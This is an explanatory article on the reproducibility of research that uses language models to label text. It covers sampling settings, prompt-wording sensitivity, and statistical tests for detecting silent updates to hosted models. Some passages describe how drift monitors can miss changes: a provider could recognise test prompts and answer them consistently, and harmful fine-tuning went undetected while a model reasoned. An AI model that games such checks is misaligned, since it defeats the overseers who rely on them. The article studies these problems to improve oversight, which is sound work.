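Users of commercial models can't install any of this software, and some can no longer set the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who asked for a temperature of 0.1 got an error message saying that the model supported only the default value of 1. *OpenAI Chat Completions*, a third-party guide, lists temperature and seed among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject.

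The rules then changed again. A user complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting by default and GPT-5.5 didn't, although more of the models now accepted one if the user turned reasoning off. A researcher who wants greedy decoding may have to give up the reasoning that makes the model good at the task. Anyone using a newer model, such as the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI recommended to developers in November 2026, would need to check which settings it accepts.

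Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.7. According to a user's report in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Anthropic's own service returns an error for any temperature other than the default. But OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, tells its users that the setting will be ignored. This is worse for science than an error, because a researcher could set the temperature to 0 for every request and report this in her paper without knowing that the model had sampled every answer.

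Without these settings, researchers can still repeat the run and report what changes. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run, though the test cases themselves were not always the same.

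### What exact repetition is good for

If a model's output is exactly repeatable, another researcher with the same model file, software and type of GPU can regenerate the published labels and expect every one to match. Even one difference shows that something in the paper's account is wrong. The published prompt may not be the one that was used, for example, or someone may have edited the labels by hand. If the output varies from run to run, a few mismatches are normal, so small errors or tampering could go unnoticed.

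Exact repetition also makes it easier to find faults in a prompt. If the political scientist adds a sentence about sarcasm and 12 labels change, she knows that the new sentence changed them. Without it, she would first have to find out how many labels change when she reruns the same prompt.

Removing run-to-run variation doesn't make the labels more accurate. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. In SGLang's normal mode, the text differed between loads for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In the deterministic mode, the text never changed, so the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load, for an accuracy of 93.63%.

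Variation had little to do with most of the normal mode's errors. At the lightest load, the normal mode got 83 problems wrong. Only 33 answers changed between loads, so at least 50 of those 83 were wrong at every load.

The answer that a deterministic mode repeats is also somewhat arbitrary. Detent gave fixed answers too, but it added numbers in a different order from SGLang's mode, and its accuracy was 93.48% with one choice of settings and 94.16% with another. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But if an article is so close to the borderline that the order of addition decides its label, two laboratories could each get perfectly repeatable results and still disagree, with no reason to treat either label as the model's true answer.

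Always taking the most probable token isn't necessarily more accurate than sampling. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), higher temperatures led to slightly better results on a test of open-ended instructions. Results on the multiple-choice test MMLU agreed with an earlier finding that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no significant difference. At a temperature of 1.5, however, performance on reasoning and programming was much worse.

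### What a fixed seed hides

vLLM and SGLang can also make sampling repeatable if the user fixes the seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives the default seed as 42. Getting the same answer repeatedly from a fixed seed can make a model look much more certain than it is.

For the difficult article from earlier, the model gives "critical" a probability of 0.6, "not" 0.3 and "mixed" 0.1. One way to sample is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick "critical" if it is below 0.6, "not" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "mixed" if it is higher. If seed 42 produces 0.73, the model will label the article "not critical" on every run with that seed. A hundred such runs will agree perfectly on a label that the model would normally give 30% of the time.

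The harm can be greater across a whole study. Suppose again that the model is evenly split on 200 of the 1,000 articles. If the software makes a separate draw for each, about 100 of them will get the label "critical", give or take seven. But if the researcher sends the same seed with every article, and the software restarts its random numbers from that seed each time, the same draw decides all 200, so either all of them get the label or none do. Rerunning the study would give the same count, so she would have no sign that anything was wrong.

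She can avoid this by giving each article its own seed, recording the seeds, and repeating the labelling with several different lists of seeds. SGLang supports this because its answers vary between seeds but are always the same for a given seed. A colleague can then reproduce every label, and comparing the results across lists shows how much each label depends on the seed.

Yuan and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend FP32 for researchers who have only enough computing power for one greedy run. They advise those with enough for more runs to sample several times and report the average with error bars.

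### What would settle the dispute

Engineers can usually remove run-to-run variation when a stored model runs on one type of machine. Thinking Machines Lab, Qin's group and Xin's group all removed it in their tests, though the mismatches on Gemma 3 show that existing software doesn't yet do so for every model.

It is less clear whether different laboratories can get the same results. Several laboratories could test this directly by running one stored model on different GPUs and comparing all the labels. If no labels changed, or too few to alter the monthly counts, critics could no longer object that stored models' answers vary by accident. For hosted models, a company would have to offer a deterministic mode and let outsiders check it by sending the same requests at busy and quiet times.

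Neither test would show whether the variation made the labels untrustworthy. To find out, researchers would have to compare repeated labels, made with different seeds and on different machines, with experts' labels. The model may give some articles the same wrong label every time, much as at least 50 of the mathematics problems got a wrong answer at every load. If most of its mistakes are of this kind, a deterministic mode will reproduce them.

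## Whether rewording a prompt changes the question or exposes noise

Suppose the political scientist runs a stored model on deterministic software and gets the same 1,000 labels every time. She changes her prompt from "Is this article critical of the government?" to "Does this article criticise the government?", and 40 labels change. Fixing the random seed wouldn't prevent this, because randomness didn't cause the changes.

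If the two prompts ask the same thing, the 40 changes are noise in the tool. If they ask different things, she has in effect used two instruments that share a model and has no reason to expect identical readings.

### Early experiments on formats and paraphrases

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied the capital letters, colons, spaces and line breaks in and around labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and the style of numbering for the options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was typically 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

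These gaps compare the best format with the worst, so they are larger than the typical gap between two formats picked at random. But ordinary choices of format could also change which model looked better. If one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

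Nobody thinks "ANSWER:" asks for something different from "Answer:", so it is hard to explain these results as a change in the question.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the words as well. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using paraphrases mostly written by GPT-3.5. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. In a task that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. If "lacks" simply stated the task more clearly, it should have helped both models.

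A person checked the automatic paraphrases and rejected about 10% in one group of tasks and 16% in another. A second person checked some of them, and the two agreed better on which paraphrases were valid in the first group (kappa 0.77) than in the second (0.49). Removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the models' rankings on measures that combined all the wordings, so bad paraphrases don't seem to explain the results.

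### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Both experiments used a program to mark each answer right or wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such programs cause much of the apparent sensitivity. If the program looks for the letter B and the model writes out the text of option B, it may mark a correct answer wrong. Another common method ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to each option. Sclar and colleagues mainly used that method, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match for many of their tasks.

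Hua and colleagues gave seven models six tests, each with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic method and also with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

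The scoring program for the mathematics test MATH could already recognise equivalent expressions, and on that test the rankings were about equally stable under both methods. This supports the argument that rigid scoring caused the unstable rankings on other tests.

The political scientist could easily make the same kind of mistake. If her script searches each reply for the word "critical", it will count "not critical" as critical. A prompt that leads the model to write longer replies could then change her totals even if the model's judgements stayed the same. She should read some of the replies before she attributes the change to the model.

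But as with repeated runs, stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

A model used as a judge may also be sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge assessed every item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. If a judge agrees with itself 97% of the time when the wording stays the same and 92% of the time when it changes, rewording has reduced agreement by five percentage points. Without the repeats, the researchers would attribute all eight points of disagreement to the wording.

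Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. Rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain the loss, because the judges could reply only with one of a few fixed labels. The loss was largest when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, where it was roughly three times the next largest loss.

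The subtraction can make a very noisy judge appear insensitive to wording, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about a judge on any task where it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

### Results with newer models

Recent models often perform about equally well across different prompts when questions have a clear answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test with three different prompts. One contained just the question, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and work step by step, and the last asked for only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference between prompts. Scores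 so close to 100% leave little room for a difference, though. Two small models scored around 60% and also showed no significant difference, but their results varied too much to show that the prompts were equivalent.

Two experiments on moral judgement also found little change. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten reworded scenarios, with or without reasoning. With only ten pairs, nine matches are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to attend first to a watercolour or a dog when it starts to rain. It found no reliable change in how often four models put the living creature first, but a stable overall rate can hide changes in individual answers.

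*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects from altering the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful of several kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 percentage points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.66. Damage to individual words, such as typos and missing small words, lowered their scores by up to 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. The researchers acknowledge that because they ran each test only once, some of the variation they attribute to prompts may be run-to-run noise.

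Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, the average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score a robot's performance from images, found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

Open-ended answers seem to vary more. *Position* (2026), a paper about attempts to influence AI search results, paraphrased 30 questions on subjects such as travel and health. GPT-5.4 cited a different set of websites after the rewording for 83% of the questions, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 might also cite different websites if asked the same question twice, so these figures don't show how much the wording contributed.

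These results don't settle how much rewording the prompt would matter for the newspaper articles. Rewording mattered most when the task was rating a summary's coherence, and deciding whether a column is critical is more like that task than like answering an exam question.

### The gene-ranking study

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested repeatability, sensitivity to rewording and correctness on the same data, a table comparing gene activity in lung cancer patients' tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the standard program DESeq2 had estimated the difference in activity and calculated an adjusted p-value, where a lower value means stronger evidence of a difference. Riasat gave the table to GPT-5.2 (through ChatGPT's developer interface), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran every prompt ten times on each model at temperature 0.

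One prompt asked for all genes with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05, and another for those between 0.05 and 0.10. A third supplied 127 borderline genes, with values up to 0.15, and asked for the 20 most likely to reflect real differences. Riasat measured the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of genes on both by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no genes in common.

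| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes up to 0.05, model against reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes from 0.05 to 0.10, model against reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 genes, model against reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 genes, one run against another | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best 20 genes, one version of the prompt against another | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

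Each of the three models chose the same 20 genes in every run, but only five of GPT-5.2's genes and none of Claude's were on the reference list. Riasat concludes that a model can be stable without being correct. The filtering tasks support this well, because the adjusted p-values were in the table and the right answer was not a matter of opinion. The reference list for adjusted p-values from 0.05 to 0.10 had 35 genes. Gemini's scores fit a list of all 127 genes up to 0.15, which would mean it ignored the 0.10 limit.

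No gene in the table had a value of 0.05 or less, so the correct answer to the prompt asking for significant genes was an empty list. Riasat's summary describes Claude's score of zero as a failure to recover the significant genes, but more likely Claude listed genes that didn't qualify. In another task, Claude gave 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, and it would be worth checking whether the table reached the model correctly.

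The reference for the best 20 genes is also questionable. The models were instructed to use both the adjusted p-value and the size of the difference, but the reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone. A model that used both could have lost marks, and Gemini's perfect score doesn't show that it followed the prompt.

Riasat describes the two versions of this prompt as semantically equivalent. In one, the models were told to use both criteria. In the other, they were told to rank primarily by the size of the difference and to use the p-value only to break ties. These are different instructions, as Riasat partly concedes elsewhere in the paper, and a statistician who followed them carefully might produce two different lists. Gemini's lists had only three of 20 genes in common, which could reflect either noise or the change in instructions. Claude's lists were identical, but that is not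 a point in its favor if it ignored the change.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so the benchmark counted a judge as inconsistent when it answered both wordings correctly.

A model can also be too insensitive to wording. Lin describes tests of whether models understand that people can have false beliefs about what is inside a container. Some models fail when the story makes the container transparent, a small change in wording that changes the right answer because the character can now see what is inside.

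### Three readings of the evidence

Some researchers treat the effect of wording as error and average it out. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. Across 20 prompt wordings at temperature 0, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. Taking the majority label from ten wordings raised average accuracy by about 9% over a single wording and made the results much more consistent. Some of that consistency arose because any two sets of ten drawn from the same 20 wordings usually overlap.

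This has the same limit as the earlier calculation for several wordings, which is that every wording has to ask the same question.

Others regard the prompt as part of the measuring procedure. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge is a model and a prompt together. In a small test with two prompts and ten questions, GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Similarly, two chemical indicators can change colour at different levels of acidity. A chemist who got a different result after switching indicators would follow one written procedure and test it, rather than blame random error in the glassware.

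The political scientist could do the same by choosing one prompt, testing it on the articles her experts have coded, and publishing its exact text. She would have to choose it before seeing the monthly counts. She would also need to repeat the test whenever she changed models, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format suited to one model often doesn't suit another.

A fixed prompt makes the labels easier to reproduce, but her readers want to know about the press, not her prompt. If a colleague tests a different prompt against the same expert labels and corrects for its errors, the two estimates should agree within their uncertainty. If they don't, at least one of the corrections has failed.

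The variation may also come from the researcher not properly defining what she wanted to measure, which JCGM calls definitional uncertainty. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with ones that contain proper instructions, and concludes that underspecified prompts are a main cause of sensitivity. Instructions and worked examples both reduced it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) similarly argues that a prompt influences which task the model infers.

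This could explain why judges were least stable when rating coherence, since nobody has defined the exact difference between a 3 and a 4, but it can't explain why a colon or a capital letter changes an answer. A study can have both vague definitions and noise in the model, and the researcher has to find out how much each contributes to the variation to decide whether to rewrite her definition or average over more prompts.

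### Question wording in surveys

Survey researchers have dealt with similar effects for decades. In a well-known American experiment, more people said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them. The two answers are logically nearly equivalent, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and some people who wouldn't allow a speech hesitate to forbid it.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) directly compares prompts with surveys. It tested several rewordings of a prompt about investors, all meant to preserve its meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. So a researcher who rewords a prompt can't rely on keeping the key words to get similar results.

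Social scientists still use surveys even though wording affects the answers. They test questions before using them, and long-running surveys often keep the same wording for years so that changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion. Treating a prompt as part of the procedure is a similar approach.

The comparison with surveys has limits. A person who has just answered one version of a question may remember it when answering another, so survey researchers usually give the two versions to different random groups. They can compare the groups but can't see which individuals would have changed their answers. A model can label the same article with both prompts in separate sessions, so the political scientist can read every article whose label changed. She can also check the labels against the judgment of experts, who can read an article and decide whether it meets a written definition. Survey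 researchers may have no such check, because respondents may not have a settled opinion behind their answers.

### "Critical of" and "negative towards"

Suppose a colleague repeats the newspaper study but asks whether each article is "negative towards the government" instead of "critical of the government". Many people would accept the new wording as a paraphrase, and for most articles the change makes no difference, but some articles fit one description better than the other.

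| Article | Critical of the government? | Negative towards the government? |
|---|---|---|
| An editorial calls on the prime minister to resign | Yes | Yes |
| A columnist supports the new hospital plan but says the costs don't add up | Yes | No |
| A humorist makes fun of the finance minister's singing | No | Yes |
| A report says unemployment has risen and blames nobody | No | Unclear |

A model that labeled the columnist and the humorist differently under the two prompts would be applying both prompts correctly. If newspapers print more jokes about ministers during an election campaign, the colleague's graph could rise while the political scientist's stays flat, and both could be right. Averaging the two graphs would produce a line that measures neither criticism nor negativity.

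Even the two prompts she started with may not be equivalent. An article that praises the government for nine paragraphs and complains about road repairs in the tenth does criticise the government, but few people would call it critical as a whole. If most of the 40 changed labels are on articles like this, her codebook needs a rule about how much criticism is enough. If they are on articles where no reasonable person would see a difference between the two prompts, the model is reacting to the phrasing.

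### An experiment that would separate the readings

Reading the 40 articles would suggest a cause, but knowing which labels changed could influence her judgement. In a better test, several trained coders would label 200 articles using the "critical of" prompt, and several others would label the same articles using the "negative towards" prompt. The model would label them twice with each prompt. Differences between coders who had the same wording, and between the model's repeated runs of the same prompt, would show how much disagreement to expect when the wording hasn't changed.

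Suppose the model changes 30 labels when the prompt is reworded and four when the same prompt is run again. If the coders' majority verdict also changes with the rewording on 25 articles, and 20 of those are among the model's 30, then most of the model's changes reflect a real difference between the questions. If the coders' verdict changes on only two articles, most of the model's changes are errors.

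She would then repeat the experiment with written rules for the difficult cases and several wordings of each question. If the rules removed most of the disagreement for both the coders and the model, the original definition was too vague. If the coders came to agree but the model's labels still changed with the wording, better definitions weren't enough to make the labels stable.

To choose between averaging and a fixed prompt, she could use half of the articles to find the most accurate single prompt. She would then use the other half to compare that prompt's labels with the majority labels from all the wordings of the same question. If the majority labels agreed better with the coders, averaging would be worth the extra runs. If the single prompt did as well, she could use it unchanged for the whole study.

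The coders might need several weeks, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

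## Whether a researcher can know that the model has not changed

If the coders take six weeks, the political scientist needs to know that the model she uses in the sixth week is the one she used in the first. With an open-weight model, she can compare the file with her stored copy. With a hosted model, she sees only the model's name and its answers, and both may look normal even after the company has changed something.

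### Four changes behind one name

The company may have changed the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Developers often fine-tune a released model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This costs far less than building a new model, so they can do it regularly.

The company may instead have kept the weights but changed how its servers compute with them, through new hardware, new software or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money).

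Companies can also change the hidden instructions or filters around the user's prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Finally, a company could send some requests to a smaller model at busy times, or a fault could send them to the wrong server. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of infrastructure faults that had degraded the answers of its Claude models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers, and reports that the problems went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet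 4 at the peak. If the political scientist had labelled her 1,000 articles at that moment, about 160 labels could have been affected, and she could not have identified them from the labels themselves.

Many services let users request a dated version of a model. The date identifies the weights the company means to run, but it doesn't protect users from a misconfigured server. An undated name gives even less assurance, because the company can point it at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an undated name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. New weights or new instructions could explain this. Kaplan adds that the study, like others of its type, didn't state how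 small a change its method could detect.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes in a hosted model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In one task, the models had to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning and gave only its verdict.

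*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but gave no evidence that it had lost a capability, although many people took the study as proof that the model was getting worse. All 500 numbers in the study's first version were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have got full marks. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

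The 84.0% comes from a later version of the study, which includes 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 got most of those right, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the reply, because the two groups chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a factor below 30. The March version may have been able to identify 16,450 as composite because it is even, but not 1,147, which is 31 × 37. The June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so its score of 51.1% is about what it would have got by guessing.

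In the programming test, the June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June programs were better than the March ones.

| GPT-4's task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of the extra text | 52% | 70% |
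| Medical exam: correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions that the model answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters when a researcher wants to repair her procedure. If the model can still do the task, a new prompt may restore the old results. But her calibration is out of date whether or not the model can still do the task, because it describes how the model behaved with the old prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about software built on these models, which may break when the models' behaviour changes.

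The June version of GPT-4 corrected some old mistakes on the medical exam and made new ones, so 12.2% of its answers changed even though its accuracy fell by only about four points.

To show that a model has changed, a researcher has to compare the difference between versions with how much the answers vary when the same version is run twice. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions. They found that 27% of the answers changed between the March and June versions, while 2.8% changed when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the difference between versions.

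The study shows what happened to people who used the undated model name when OpenAI moved it from one version to the other. It is not evidence of silent updates, because OpenAI offered both versions under separate dated names, so researchers could still request the March version.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A researcher can check for a silent update by saving some answers and later comparing them with new answers to the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers.

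Suppose the model writes 50-token continuations of a paragraph. Two March answers have the same token in the same position 20 times on average, and so do two June answers, but a March answer and a June answer match only 15 times on average. The test adds the two same-month averages and subtracts twice the average for answers from different months, which gives 20 + 20 − 2 × 15, or 10. The result should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. To see whether 10 could be due to chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least that much.

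A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It nearly always detected when one model replaced another, but sometimes missed the change when both were from the Llama family.

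Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. So a researcher who reports the name of an open-weight model but uses it through a hosting company may not have used the model that her readers can download.

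*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for this test. The test's power to detect quantization in a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The paper also reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, which it counts as false alarms. They are false alarms if the question is whether the company swapped the weights, but they may be real warnings for the political scientist, since software that changes the text of the answers could also change her labels.

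Users who can run the model themselves can also compare the hosted model with a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the hosted model's answer among the copy's own answers, usually about 100 of them. If the two models are the same, high and low ranks should be equally common. This only works for open-weight models, whose users could avoid the problem by using the local copy for the whole study.

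### Watching the probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These carry much more information than the answer does. If the probability of "critical" falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the label will usually stay the same, but a researcher who sees the probabilities can tell that something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues sent services the prompt "x" and asked for a single token with its probabilities. These probabilities fluctuated even when the model had not changed, partly because of server load, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour this way would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for a short algebra exam.

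Researchers monitored 189 models on ten companies' services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of monitoring one model. None of the suspected changes were in the 19 OpenAI models. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although their users might expect them to be more stable.

No company confirmed any of these changes. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so the true number of changes may be higher. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and a fault that affects only some requests is harder to see. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the average result moves by only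 16% of the difference between that server's results and a working server's.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter returned probabilities. For the others, the later paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature near 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a very small change can make the model produce one of them every time. The researchers found such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. On most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes about as well as tracking probabilities did, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the best earlier method that uses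 only the answers. It requires a low temperature, which users can't set on some newer commercial models.

### How small a change a test can find

These methods are good at detecting that something has changed, but they might detect a different graphics card even when it alters none of the labels. The political scientist needs to know whether the change affects her results, and if she finds no effect, how large an effect she could have missed.

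With the instrument Kaplan published in October 2026, a researcher can answer both questions for a model's "disposition", such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests or to decline power it doesn't need. To measure the tendency to decline power, the instrument uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, and a second model sorts the answers into categories. Kaplan starts with a null test, in which the same model answers everything twice. In 40 such comparisons, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two comparisons, about as many as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

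The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, because a result must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of studies to reach significance. With 30 questions, the minimum was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer and up to 11 points for more variable models. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum requires four times as many questions.

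The political scientist can do the same calculation. Her model agreed with the experts on 168 of the 200 hand-coded articles, or 84%. Suppose a new version corrects some mistakes and makes new ones, so that one article in ten switches between right and wrong. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.10/200), or about 2.2 points, and multiplying by 2.8 gives about 6 points. She would probably notice a fall from 84% to 77%, but she could easily miss a fall to 81%. To detect a fall of about three points reliably, she would need about 800 hand-coded articles.

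A researcher can detect a change more easily by counting how many labels differ from an earlier run than by checking accuracy. If reruns usually change four of the 200 labels and today's run changes 20, the model has almost certainly changed, even if its accuracy is still 84%.

Kaplan also found that one setting can make a test miss a large change. Fine-tuning a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, made no detectable difference while the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, the model gave the desired answers 30 points less often than a version trained on good advice. The political scientist should therefore run her check with the same settings she uses for labelling. Kaplan tested deliberate changes to two open-weight models, not updates by a company. Readings of an unchanged model could also differ by up to three points between servers.

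| Method | What the user needs | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | Saved answers, or a trusted copy of the model | Several kinds of quantization and watermarking, with median power of 77% in one study but under 20% for a smaller model in another | Under $1 per test |
| Tracking probabilities | A service that returns them | As little as one step of fine-tuning | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
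| Near-tied prompts | A low temperature setting | About the same as tracking probabilities | One-thirtieth of earlier methods that use only answers |
| Fixed questions with a null test | Questions on the behaviour of interest and a way to score the answers | Shifts of 3 to 11 points with 30 questions | A few hundred answers per version |

A sensible plan is to run one of the cheap tests every day during the study and relabel the 200 articles whenever it signals a change. The researcher would then know roughly when the model changed and whether the change affected the labels. If the test signals nothing, she still can't be sure the model stayed the same. A company could even recognise the test prompts and answer them consistently, though Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere and damaging the company's reputation if anyone found out.

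### When the model is gone

Detecting a change doesn't help a researcher who needs the old model back. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. Researchers can now lose access to the models they are studying even sooner.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had open models on a commercial service list the rules and conditions in written prompts, and measured how well the lists from repeated runs agreed. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the study's main ranking.

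Sarkar also audited seven of the study's claims and assumptions. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model was still strongly supported. That model ranked last in 99% of simulated repeats of the study, each with a different mix of prompts. Most of the other six fell short for reasons unrelated to withdrawn models. For example, half the rows in the ranking changed when Sarkar used a different, equally reasonable rule to combine repeated measurements.

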